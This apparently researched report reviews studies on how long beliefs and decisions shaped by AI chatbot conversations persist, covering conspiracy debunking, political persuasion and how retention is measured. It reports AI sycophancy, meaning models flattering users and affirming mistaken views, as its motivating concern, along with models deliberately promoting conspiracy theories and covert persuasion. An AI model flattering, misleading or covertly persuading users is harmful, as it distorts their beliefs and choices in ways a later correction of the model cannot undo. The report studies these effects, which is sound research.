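# How long beliefs and decisions shaped by AI chatbots last

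## What can outlast a conversation, and how persistence is measured

AI chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language using large language models, which learn to write from very large collections of text. People ask them for facts and news summaries, and discuss politics and personal questions with them. Since 2024, a series of experiments has shown that a single text conversation with a chatbot can change what a person believes. How much of that change remains weeks or months later is a separate question. It becomes pressing when the chatbot was at fault, because a developer that finds its model misleading or flattering users can roll it back, retrain it or withdraw it, but none of these fixes changes what users already believe or have done.

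Developers count on being able to correct a model after they release it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains the company's policy of "iterative deployment", which is to release systems step by step, study how people use them, and apply the lessons to the next system. OpenAI says that deployment done this way "aids rather than opposes safety". It also lists as a possible failure an AI that might "influence humans to take actions they would otherwise not". Correcting the next system protects its future users, but whether it helps people who used the previous one depends on how long the influence lasts. OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering.

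### Four kinds of residue

A conversation with a chatbot can change what someone believes or how certain they are, and it can lead to a decision or a habit. These effects call for different measurements and do not fade in the same way. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her manager is treating her unfairly, and it says yes too readily. After the developer has corrected the model, she may still hold a new belief, or feel sure of something she had only suspected. She may also have resigned, or got used to taking such questions to the chatbot.

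Studies often measure belief and certainty on one scale. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had participants rate a conspiracy theory from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). One point on such a scale is a percentage point (pp). A fall of 20 pp can make a believer less sure (90 to 70) or turn a believer into a doubter (60 to 40). Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, measured conviction and opinion change separately. Their 770 Italian participants talked with a chatbot about the same topic once a week for four weeks. After each session, they rated how strongly they held to their initial arguments and how far the conversation had changed their views. Conviction showed considerable inertia over the four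 weeks, despite the repeated conversations.

The effects of a decision can last even if the belief behind it does not. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had just talked with a persuasive AI gave about 21 pence more than those who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. About four and a half months later, the team offered participants a new £1 and the same choice, and could no longer detect an effect of the conversation. But the charity still had the money from the first session. The stakes are higher for someone who resigns on a chatbot's advice, and changing her mind later does not give her the job back.

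Of the effects that can outlast a conversation, the habit of turning to the chatbot is the hardest to find in the data. Researchers have more often measured trust, which may lead to a habit but is not the same thing. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Participants whose chatbot had promoted the theory reported more trust in AI afterwards than those whose chatbot had argued against it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot platform and found that average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale in the weeks before the main experiment. They were paying people to use it, so the figures don't measure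 who would have come back unpaid. Habit also affects who can benefit when a model is corrected, because a user who keeps returning may get a better answer from the corrected model, while someone who left after one bad conversation will not.

### Persuasion and validation

To persuade someone is to move them to a view they did not hold. To validate someone is to tell them that a belief or choice they already hold is right, which tends to strengthen it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm a user's views, actions or self-image whether or not this is warranted. A sycophantic model therefore influences people mainly through validation, but the experiments that have done most to establish how long AI influence lasts tested persuasion. In the 2024 conspiracy study, Costello and colleagues had the model argue against theories that participants believed. Velez and colleagues had theirs argue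 against each participant's existing position on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone.

Studies can miss the effects of validation more easily than those of persuasion. Someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues may have run into this limit when they compared AI with human persuaders in experiments on political attitudes. AI's lead over humans was 8.7 pp at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 pp at the 75th, and they suggest that people who already agreed may have had less room to move. Validation can also sustain a belief that might otherwise weaken as its holder hears other opinions. If agreement stays at 80 among people whose chatbot agreed with them and falls to 70 among everyone else, the chatbot has had an effect of 10 pp, but a researcher who only compared the first group before and after would find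 no change.

Persuasion and validation probably also differ in how often they happen. For eight weeks, Velez and colleagues ran a chatbot that raised arguments about basic income only when a conversation offered a natural opening. Even after the team added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to the platform, 40% of the people in this chatbot's group never had a conversation in which basic income came up. The group's attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation. A validating chatbot does not have to wait for an opening, because users bring their own views to the conversation. A figure for how much persuasion survives therefore should not be applied unchanged to sycophancy, which differs in the direction of influence, the starting point and the number of occasions.

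### The recontact experiment

Researchers usually measure persistence with a randomized experiment and a later follow-up. In the conspiracy study by Costello and colleagues, each participant first described a theory they believed and the evidence for it. The model condensed this into a short statement, and the participant rated their belief in it. The researchers then randomly assigned 60% of participants to a dialogue in which the model argued against the theory, and 40% to a similarly structured conversation about a neutral topic. After three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average, everyone rated the statement again. The researchers asked participants to rate it again 10 days and two months later, and reported that the reduction in belief was still there at two months.

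Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average before the chat, so that a later difference between them can be put down to the conversation. The neutral chat matters because it gives the control group the same experience of typing to a chatbot for several minutes, minus the argument. The difference between the treated and the control group right after the conversation is the immediate effect. The same difference at a later follow-up is the residual effect. Dividing one by the other gives the retention share:

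retention share = (residual effect ÷ immediate effect) × 100%

A hypothetical example shows why the control group has to stay in the calculation to the end. Two groups of 100 people believe a false claim, rating their belief in it at 80 on average. One group has a debunking dialogue and the other has a neutral chat.

| Average belief (0–100) | Before the chat | Right after | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
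| Treated group | 80 | 59 | 65 |
| Control group | 80 | 79 | 75 |
| Difference | 0 | 20 | 10 |

The immediate effect is 20 pp, the residual effect is 10 pp, and the retention share is 50%. An analyst who looked only at the treated group would see a fall of 21 pp, of which 15 pp remained, and would report a retention share of 71%. The error comes from drift in the control group, which fell from 80 to 75 without hearing any argument. News coverage could cause this drift, and so could the way researchers choose participants, since people who qualify for a study with an unusually high rating one day tend to give a more ordinary rating the next.

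Ratings in real control groups also drift. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) tested whether a guided conversation could make people more aware that their own beliefs may be wrong. Between the first and second ratings, the treated group rose by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale, and the control group, which had an unrelated conversation, rose by 0.073. More than a quarter of the treated group's gain therefore did not come from the treatment. The four-week study by Carrillo and colleagues compared participants with themselves across sessions. That design works well for tracking convictions over time, but it cannot separate the chatbot's influence from such drift.

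A retention share is also an average over people, so 50% could mean that everyone kept half of the change, or that half of them kept all of it and the rest kept none. Mahjabin and Baten counted the individuals whose humility score had risen by more than measurement error could plausibly explain. Right after the conversation, these were 14.5% of the treated group and 4.5% of the control group, so most treated participants showed no reliable individual change. A small effect on everybody and a large effect on a few can produce the same average, but they are different problems for a developer deciding whom to warn about a faulty model.

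### How a retention share can mislead

Attrition, the loss of participants between the first session and the follow-up, is the most familiar difficulty. It does limited damage to the comparison when the same kinds of people leave both groups, but more when the treatment affects who leaves. Suppose that 20 of the 100 treated people in the invented example moved as much as the others at first, but have since gone all the way back to 80 and ignore the follow-up invitation because they remember the chat as a waste of time. The remaining 80 people average about 61, so the residual effect appears to be almost 14 pp and the retention share 69%, although the whole group has kept only half of the initial effect.

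Researchers can guard against this by filling in the missing answers pessimistically. Costello and colleagues assumed that the 14% of participants who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief, and still found an effect of 12.7 pp, against 16.8 pp right after the chat. In the invented example the same assumption would bring the estimate back to the correct 50%. (The figures are those of the original publication. The journal *Science* later attached an expression of concern to the paper, after its authors found that they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently; according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the reanalysis matched the original in direction, significance and substantive size.)

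It also helps to calculate the immediate and later effects in the same people. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in their political experiments after five to ten months, 2,782 of roughly 4,000 answered. The team recomputed the immediate effect for the conversations it could follow up and got 12.9 pp, of which 1.9 pp remained. Dividing the remaining effect by the immediate effect in the full original sample would have mixed a change in attitudes with a change in who was answering. People who had talked with an AI and people who had talked with a human returned at similar rates, which is reassuring, though the two groups could still have lost different kinds of people. AI's advantage over humans held up when the team reweighted the sample and calculated bounds for selective dropout.

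Participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want. Someone who has just heard ten minutes of argument for a policy and then sees the same question about it again can guess the study's purpose more easily than someone who has been chatting about autumn, as the control group did at the end of the basic income experiment. Part of the immediate effect may therefore be politeness. If the politeness wears off by the follow-up, the retention share falls even if the sincere part of the change lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect people still show after months is hard to explain as inattention or a wish to please. This argument is persuasive for the 1.9 pp that remained, but it leaves open how much of the original 12.9 pp was sincere. At short intervals, memory may raise the retention share, since people who recall their earlier rating may repeat it to be consistent.

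A retention share, the later effect divided by the immediate one, is unreliable when the immediate effect is small. The eight weeks of hidden persuasion about basic income had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from zero to 0.069. If Velez and colleagues had followed participants for another month, calculating a retention share would have meant dividing by a number that might be zero, and the result could have been almost anything. The share can also be imprecise when the immediate effect is clear. In a side experiment, the same team had the chatbot present social media favorably to one group, whose attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later the effect was 0.101, a retention share of 60%. The uncertainty in the later figure alone runs from about 0.02 to 0.18, or from roughly an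 eighth of the immediate effect to slightly more than all of it.

The retention share is sometimes above 100%. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) uses an index of how far participants' moral judgments moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. Right after the chat, the index was 0.087, compared with −0.020 after a neutral conversation, a difference of 0.107. Two weeks later, the figures were 0.158 and 0.030, a difference of 0.128, so the retention share was 120%. Participants may have kept thinking and moved further. But chance would explain the growth just as well, because the study had only about fifty participants and the index in the neutral condition alone rose by nearly half the size of the original effect.

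A retention percentage also doesn't show how large the remaining effect is. The 1.9 pp left in the political experiments is about 14% of the immediate effect, by the authors' calculation. A conversation that moved people by only 1.9 pp and lost none of that effect would have 100% retention, but the remaining effect would be the same size.

A study can report "no significant decay" even if an effect may have faded substantially. Mahjabin and Baten found an effect on humility of 0.187 points both right after the conversation and 14 days later, and report a "retention ratio" of 1.02 "without detectable decay". Their 95% interval for the difference between the two effects runs from −0.092 to 0.091 points. No decay is the best single estimate, but the experiment had 400 participants, some of whom did not return, and could not rule out that the effect shrank or grew by about half. The conspiracy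 study was more precise relative to the size of its effect. Its immediate effect was 16.8 pp, and the interval for the change in belief between the end of the chat and the two-month follow-up was −2.24 to 2.31 pp.

An effect can also be statistically significant at follow-up and still be mostly gone, as with the 1.9 pp in the political experiments, whose interval of 0.4 to 3.3 pp excludes zero. Separate tests are needed to show whether any effect remains and whether it has faded. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) includes both. Its main analysis compares each intervention with a neutral condition immediately afterwards and again at two weeks. A supplementary analysis tests whether the gap between each intervention and the neutral condition changed over that time among the 444 participants who answered on both occasions. The share of the effect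 that remains is more useful than either test result alone. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained one month after people had discussed British political issues with GPT-4o.

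## Conspiracy beliefs and factual misconceptions after debunking dialogues

In a debunking dialogue, the model argues against a false belief that the user holds. These dialogues have produced some of the most durable changes measured after a conversation with AI. The main example is the conspiracy study that Costello and colleagues published in *Science* in September 2024. Its two-month result comes from a single sample, and the researchers have since had to correct the data behind it, so confidence in it depends heavily on how well later experiments support it.

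### How the 2024 conversations worked

Most attempts to correct conspiracy theories give everyone the same rebuttal. Costello and colleagues suspected that these attempts fail because believers often know a lot about their theory and have particular reasons for holding it that a standard text does not address. So they built each conversation around the participant's own theory and evidence. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarized each participant's view in a short statement, which the participant rated. The model was instructed to phrase the statement as an assertion and not to call it a conspiracy theory, so that the participant would accept it as a fair account of their view.

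For the dialogue, the model received the theory, the participant's rating and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" the user to stop believing the theory. The participant's own reasons served as the opening message, so the model could respond to them from its first reply. Its replies often ran to several hundred words. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The control group talked with the same model about the American medical system or their experiences with firefighters, or debated whether cats or dogs are better.

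The 774 people in Study 1 initially rated their belief in their theory at about 84 out of 100 on average. The immediate effect was 16.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). Everyone in the analysis started at or above 50, the point marked "uncertain". After the conversation, 27.4% of the treated group were below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

Study 1 had opened with a questionnaire about 15 well-known conspiracy theories, which might have prompted people to name a theory they had hardly thought about before. The team therefore ran a second study without the questionnaire. Study 2 also disabled pasting, so that participants could not easily submit answers written by a chatbot. The effect in Study 2 was 12.3 pp, with an interval of 10.1 to 14.7 pp.

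The effect varied with how much the theory meant to people. Among those who called it extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by only 5.8 pp (interval 0.3 to 11.4 pp). People with more trust in AI or in institutions changed their minds more.

### Two months later

Only Study 1 had follow-ups, which 631 people answered after ten days and 529 after two months. Average belief in the treated group had changed by less than 1 percentage point both times, and neither change was statistically significant.

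This comparison uses only the treated group, so it does not account for drift in the control group. Costello and colleagues therefore also compared the two groups at each follow-up.

Participants in Study 1 also rated the 15 well-known conspiracy theories again after the conversation, although the model had not argued against them. Among the theories that a participant had believed at the outset, average belief fell by 9.4 pp in the treated group and 3.3 pp in the control group. More than a third of the treated group's fall was therefore drift that would have happened anyway, leaving an immediate effect of about 6.1 pp. Two months later, the groups differed by 5.3 pp, a retention share of roughly 88%. The interval for the later difference, 2.3 to 8.4 pp, is consistent with substantial fading or none.

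Dropout also leaves more uncertainty than the study's original check suggests. Its 12.7 pp estimate, which counts missing participants as fully reverted, assumes that 14% were missing, which is close to the loss after ten days. After two months, 32% of the treated group and 31% of the control group were missing. If the people who answered had kept the whole effect and everyone else had lost it, the average effect for the full sample would be about 11 pp, or two thirds of the original 16.8 pp.

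That calculation is deliberately pessimistic. Dropout was almost equal in the two groups, and the treated participants who dropped out had started with nearly the same level of belief as those who came back. The dropouts could still have responded differently to the conversation, but it is unlikely that all of them returned to their old view.

After the debunking dialogue in Study 2, participants said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory did not change significantly, though few had been willing beforehand. Study 2 had no follow-up, so it is unknown whether anyone acted on these intentions.

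### The expression of concern and the correction

*Science* issued its expression of concern in June 2026. *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* (Phelan, 2026) reports that the authors had learned that some of the reported values were hard to reproduce from the public dataset. They found that the screening differed between the manuscript and the analysis code, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the published data. Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the findings or conclusions would change.

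Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected tables in September 2026 in their paper's public data record, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024, updated 2026). The corrected samples contain 748 people in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 had complete belief ratings from before and after the conversation. The accepted manuscript's methods section had listed 774 and 1,553 participants, a total of 2,327, but its abstract gave 2,190.

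The updated record still describes a reduction in belief of about 20% that remained two months later. Its description gives no new point estimates, so the 16.8 and 12.3 pp above and the follow-up results are the original values. The correction also keeps the original rules for whom to include in the persistence analysis.

The sample of Study 1, which had the follow-ups, shrank by 26 people, or about 3%, and that of Study 2 by 207, or about 13%. A net loss of 3% is unlikely to have changed the average much, unless many more records were removed and others added. The larger weakness of the two-month result is that it comes from 529 people in one study.

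The immediate effect has clearer independent support than its persistence. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two experiments. The article does not mention a follow-up in either experiment.

### Other believers and other theories

The researchers also put their chatbot on a public website, which drew more than 30,000 visitors in its first months, although most left without completing a conversation. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) examined the answers of those who finished and agreed to share their data. After the conversation, 61% were less certain of their theory, 23% were as certain as before and 17% were more certain. The most common pair of answers, given by 9%, was a certainty of 100 both before and after.

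These visitors were unusually educated, and 68% leaned Democratic. Some were probably testing the chatbot or joking, and there was no control group or follow-up. The figures are therefore weak evidence of the size of the effect, but they show how differently people can respond to the same kind of conversation. The 17% who became more certain may include some people who were annoyed by the argument and some who moved the slider carelessly.

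Later controlled experiments suggest that these dialogues reduce conspiracy beliefs whether people think they are talking to an AI or a human. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found this in a preregistered experiment (one whose analysis plan the researchers fix in advance) with 955 participants. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* used the same basic design with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, labeled as an AI for some participants and as a human for others, and belief fell in both groups.

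The approach also works on beliefs that involve hostility toward a group. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), describes an experiment with 1,224 American adults who endorsed such a theory. A debunking dialogue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered belief relative to two control conditions. It also improved opinions of Jews among participants who started with an unfavorable view. ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism and supported the study, calls the reduction in belief durable.

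Beliefs about election fraud are a harder test because they are tied to party loyalty. In the 2024 study, Costello and colleagues found an immediate effect of 10.6 pp among people who had chosen a theory about the 2020 US presidential election. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed that the election had involved fraud. One version of the chatbot tailored its arguments to the information behind a participant's claim, and another to the participant's values. Both lowered confidence in the claim more than a neutral conversation or a plain statement that it was incorrect. The two versions did not differ significantly, and confidence fell most among the people who had been most convinced. These are immediate effects, so they do not show how long the change lasted.

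In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026), Republicans received a large amount of accurate and balanced information about how trustworthy elections are. They became more confident in US elections in general, and more likely to believe that the 2020 and 2024 elections had been free of widespread fraud. Earlier attempts to change such beliefs with facts had failed. The paper describes the increase as durable and attributes it to people learning the facts. If this is right, a chatbot may be a convenient way to deliver a lot of relevant information, but the back-and-forth may not be essential to making the change last.

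There is less evidence on whether changes in beliefs about vaccines and climate change last. In the 2024 study, belief in conspiracy theories about the COVID-19 pandemic fell by 11.8 percentage points right after the conversation. In their work on chatbots that promote conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues note that other experiments have used AI dialogues to address skepticism about vaccines and climate change. But an immediate change in attitude doesn't show whether more people get vaccinated a month later.

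In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had American adults use ChatGPT to check claims about the climate. How credible participants found the claims and the answers depended mainly on their own characteristics. Younger people and those who already accepted the scientific consensus found them more credible. The analysis was correlational, so it cannot show how much the conversations changed anyone's mind or how long any change lasted.

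### Theories that are only days old

Language models can draw on decades of work by journalists and investigators to rebut the best-known conspiracy theories. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested theories for which few rebuttals existed yet. They ran one experiment 3 to 11 days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, and another 6 to 8 days after the September 2025 murder of the political activist Charlie Kirk, when somewhat more information was available.

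The analysis covered 472 people with conspiratorial views about the first event and 1,042 with such views about the second. Half had a debunking dialogue of at least five rounds with a version of Google's Gemini Pro. A quarter read a list of 15 verified facts about the event, and the other quarter debated cats and dogs with the model. The table shows how far the debunking dialogue moved people compared with each alternative, in points on a 0–100 scale.

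| Rating | Trump: against unrelated chat | Trump: against fact list | Kirk: against unrelated chat | Kirk: against fact list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in own theory | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.5 | −6.5 |
| There is a cover-up or conspiracy | −7.0 | −3.2 (n.s.) | −7.5 | −5.9 |
| There are hidden factors | −7.6 | −4.5 | −7.6 | −6.2 |
| Trust in the official explanation | +2.4 (n.s.) | −0.1 (n.s.) | +5.1 | +2.2 (n.s.) |

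(n.s. = not statistically significant)

The effect on people's own theories was less than half of the 16.8 pp in the 2024 study. A lack of counterevidence may be part of the reason. In the Trump conversations, the model relied less on facts and reasoning, and more often stressed how little was known and advised people to wait for reliable sources. In the Kirk conversations, though, it argued much as it had against older theories, and the effect was hardly larger than in the Trump conversations. Participants' lower initial belief may therefore also have mattered, because it had less room to fall. Conspiratorial belief averaged about 64 across the three measures in these two experiments, while the 2024 participants had started at about 84.

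The model also had limited knowledge of the events it discussed. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, it wrongly told the participant that Kirk had not been murdered. Only seven of these participants were among the believers the team analyzed, and excluding them did not substantively change the immediate effects.

In both follow-ups, the researchers asked about a new event instead of the original one. The results therefore show whether doubt about one conspiracy theory carries over to another, but they cannot be used to calculate a retention share for the original belief.

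Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, the police found a gunman hiding on his property. Of the believers in the original experiment, 270 answered questions about this second incident. Compared with the other participants, those in the debunking group had about half the odds of expecting that only a few powerful people would ever know the truth, and about half the odds of expecting that it would stay hidden from most people.

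The Kirk follow-up was larger and preregistered, and its results were weaker. Two and a half weeks after Kirk's death, an attacker shot at worshippers and set fire to a Latter-day Saint church in Michigan. Among the 872 believers who answered questions about this attack, those who had gone through the debunking dialogue were no less inclined to suspect a conspiracy. The estimated difference was 0.5 pp, with an interval from 3.3 pp less suspicion to 2.4 pp more.

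They did score 3.3 pp lower on general conspiracy beliefs, such as the idea that hidden groups control world events. But the people who came back were not a random selection, and when the researchers weighted the answers to allow for this, the difference shrank to 2.3 pp and was no longer significant. The researchers also used a correlational method to estimate that about 12% of the change in an individual's beliefs about Kirk was visible in their beliefs about the church attack.

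The Kirk follow-up deserves more weight than the Trump result because it had more than three times as many participants and an analysis plan fixed in advance. Fewer people initially suspected a conspiracy behind the church attack, which may have made an effect harder to find. These findings don't contradict the two-month result from 2024, because a person can keep doubting one theory and still be open to another.

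### Psychology myths and the textbook comparison

Factual misconceptions allow a cleaner test than conspiracy beliefs because researchers can write a good standard correction in advance and compare it with the chatbot. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, recruited 375 people who believed at least one myth about psychology, such as that we use only 10% of our brain. They adapted the software from the 2024 conspiracy study and kept its three rounds, neutral topics, and follow-ups at ten days and two months.

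One group talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the myth they believed most strongly, and it argued against the myth with evidence and explanations. Another group read a textbook-style passage about theirs, and the control group had a neutral chat. The debunking dialogue reduced belief more than the textbook-style passage did, both right after the session and ten days later. After two months, belief levels in the two groups had converged, and both groups still believed their myths less than the control group did.

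Part of the correction therefore lasted two months in both groups, but the chatbot's advantage over the textbook did not. Corbett and Tangen conclude that a brief session needs reinforcement for the change to last. They planned for about 75 people per group at the follow-ups, which is enough to detect a fairly large difference but may have missed a modest advantage for the chatbot.

The 2024 study by Costello and colleagues had no group of participants who read a well-made rebuttal of their conspiracy theory, so it could not show whether such a text would have done as well as the chatbot after two months. Correction may also work differently for conspiracy beliefs than for myths about the brain. Corbett and Tangen point out that conspiracy theories tend to form connected systems bound up with a person's identity, while a brain myth is usually an isolated error. Conspiracy believers' reasons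 also vary so much that a single text for them is harder to write, and a chatbot's ability to answer each person's reasons may matter more there.

Participants' impressions did not reliably reflect what they had learned. Both groups that talked with an AI reported more engagement and confidence than the textbook readers did, although one of these groups had only a neutral chat that did not correct any misconceptions.

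### Evidence against a belief

In all of these debunking dialogues, the model tried to give people reasons to abandon a false belief, and in the 2024 study those reasons were nearly always accurate. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims from a selection of conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. The authors also used GPT-4 Turbo to classify the arguments in the transcripts. It rated the use of evidence for alternative explanations as extensive in 83% of the conversations, and attempts to build rapport as mostly moderate. The authors had not systematically checked these classifications against human judgment, but *Just the facts*, an experiment that compared eight versions of the dialogue, also suggests that factual evidence is what changes people's beliefs.

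A sycophantic model instead leaves out the evidence against what the user already thinks. After a debunking dialogue, someone who looks up the model's claims will usually find that they are accurate. After a chatbot affirms a mistaken belief, the user may come across facts that contradict it, which could weaken the belief, or may avoid such facts because the question seems settled. The debunking experiments cannot show which is more common, because the researchers never had the chatbot tell believers they were right.

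## Political and moral attitudes from one week to ten months

Changes in people's views on policies, candidates and moral questions after AI dialogues have mostly faded faster than the changes in conspiracy beliefs in the 2024 study by Costello and colleagues. In the two largest studies that recontacted people after about a month, between a third and two fifths of the immediate effect remained. In the longest follow-up, at five to ten months, about a seventh remained. Results for the first two weeks are less consistent, because those studies were small or lost many participants.

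### The first two weeks

In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could raise support for transgender rights among American adults. Participants first answered a questionnaire about the moral values that mattered most to them, such as fairness, loyalty or respect for authority, and the researchers instructed the model to argue using those values. They then randomly assigned 2,877 people to either a conversation of about six exchanges or no conversation.

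Right after the conversation, the treated group felt 3.9 points warmer toward transgender people than the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. A week later the difference was 1.7 points, or 43% of the initial difference, with an interval from −0.7 to 4.7. The effect on people's willingness to act, for example by signing a petition, fell from 0.23 to 0.04 standard deviations. The effect on agreement with statements about equal rights and legal protection barely changed, from 0.088 standard deviations on the day to 0.087 a week later.

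The researchers concluded that there was little evidence of a lasting effect, since none of these differences was statistically significant at follow-up once they had adjusted for dropout. That conclusion fits the results for warmth and willingness to act. For agreement with equal rights, though, the estimate did not change but became less certain because more than half of the participants did not return.

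Dropout also complicates the immediate effects. During the first session, 12.2% of the treated group left, compared with 1.5% of the control group, and some may have left because they disliked what the chatbot was telling them. The figures above adjust for this, but only using participants' recorded characteristics. Without any adjustment, the effect on warmth would be 5.2 points at first and 3.8 points a week later, or 73% of the initial effect.

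Changes in moral judgments seemed to persist better in the small study mentioned earlier, which had a retention share of 120%. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Yue Teng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong had 53 people rate eight short scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each scene, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the scenes, the chatbot argued for a more lenient view if the rating was above 5 and for a stricter one if it was below. For the other four, it chatted about something neutral. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated the scenes again.

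The apparent growth comes from an index of proportional change. It disappears in the plain ratings for leniency, the only direction in which the chatbot had pushed everyone who returned. Where it had argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings of the neutral scenes also drifted down, from 5.58 to 5.55 and then 5.38. Subtracting this drift leaves an effect of 0.47 points both times, or 100% retention.

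Even this figure is uncertain. The chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where unusually high or low ratings tend to drift anyway. Subtracting the drift in the neutral scenes' ratings doesn't remove this tendency, because those ratings averaged near the middle to begin with. The researchers report that supplementary analyses ruled it out as an explanation. But with 47 participants, the study could have missed a considerable weakening of the effect over time. The conversations also slightly changed how much punishment participants thought the wrongdoers deserved, but that difference was gone after two weeks.

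### About a month later

In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had British adults rate their agreement with statements on a political issue before and after discussing it with a model that was trying to persuade them, for nine minutes on average. In the first of the study's three experiments, they followed up a month later and found that 36% of GPT-4o's effect remained from participants' first chat and 42% from their second.

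The immediate effect was about 10 pp, so roughly 4 pp remained. (The 10 pp follows from another of their results: a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 pp more than a 200-word message by the same model, which made it 41% more persuasive.)

Preferences between presidential candidates are harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the immediate effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale running from one candidate to the other.

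Lin and colleagues recontacted participants more than a month later (after 41 days, according to a referee's report in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*), and about 84% responded. The researchers estimated that 34% of the original shift remained, or 25% if everyone who did not respond had gone back to their initial view. These percentages differ from the retention shares used so far, which divide one difference between groups by another.

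### The estimator of Lin and colleagues

Each participant gave three ratings: before the conversation (t0), right after it (t1) and at the follow-up (t2). Lin and colleagues used the change a person had shown right after the conversation to predict the change that was visible at the follow-up:

t2 − t0 = b0 + b1 × (t1 − t0) + b2 × t0

The study measures persistence with the coefficient b1, which would be 1 if everyone kept exactly the change they had made and 0 if the immediate change did not predict where people stood a month later. The estimate was 0.34, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.44.

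This method has more statistical power than comparing the groups' averages again at follow-up. By then the average difference may be less than a point, while individual answers vary by far more, so a comparison of averages can easily miss it. The regression also accounts for how far each person moved during the conversation. People who did not move have no change to retain, so they only add noise to a comparison of averages.

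Lin and colleagues checked this with simulated data, using 400 combinations of sample size, effect size and persistence. Comparing the groups at follow-up detected the remaining effect in 41% of the combinations, compared with 85% for the regression.

This analysis has more power but does not support a causal interpretation, because the researchers randomly assigned which candidate the chatbot would support, not how far each participant would move. People who moved a lot may differ from those who moved little in ways that also affect their later answers. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is correlational. They argue that a hidden cause is unlikely to have distorted it, because it would have had to shift the second and third ratings but not the first, which participants gave only about eight minutes before the second.

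Imprecise answers are a problem even without a hidden cause. Suppose the conversation affected no one, and each person's ratings varied randomly by a few points around a fixed attitude. The first two ratings would predict the third equally well, so the regression would give each about half the weight. This would make b1 nearly 0.5, even though there was no persuasion to persist. The simulations do not cover this case because they treat all of the immediate change as an effect of the conversation.

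In real data, such fluctuation would pull b1 away from the true share and toward one half, so an estimate of 0.34 is more likely to be too high than too low. A direct comparison of the two groups, which unlike b1 is protected by random assignment, gives a remaining share of 26%, but the remaining effect was not statistically significant.

The two methods differ more on voting intentions. The regression gives a persistence of 0.50 for the intention to vote for Harris and 0.63 for the intention to vote for Trump. In the direct comparison, the effect on intended Harris votes was about 3 percentage points both right after the conversation and at follow-up, while the effect on intended Trump votes fell from 2.2 points to 0.04. Both follow-up figures have a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so neither reliably shows how much of the effect remained. Even so, the regression's higher figure for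 Trump cannot replace a measured difference between the groups.

### One group over eighteen weeks

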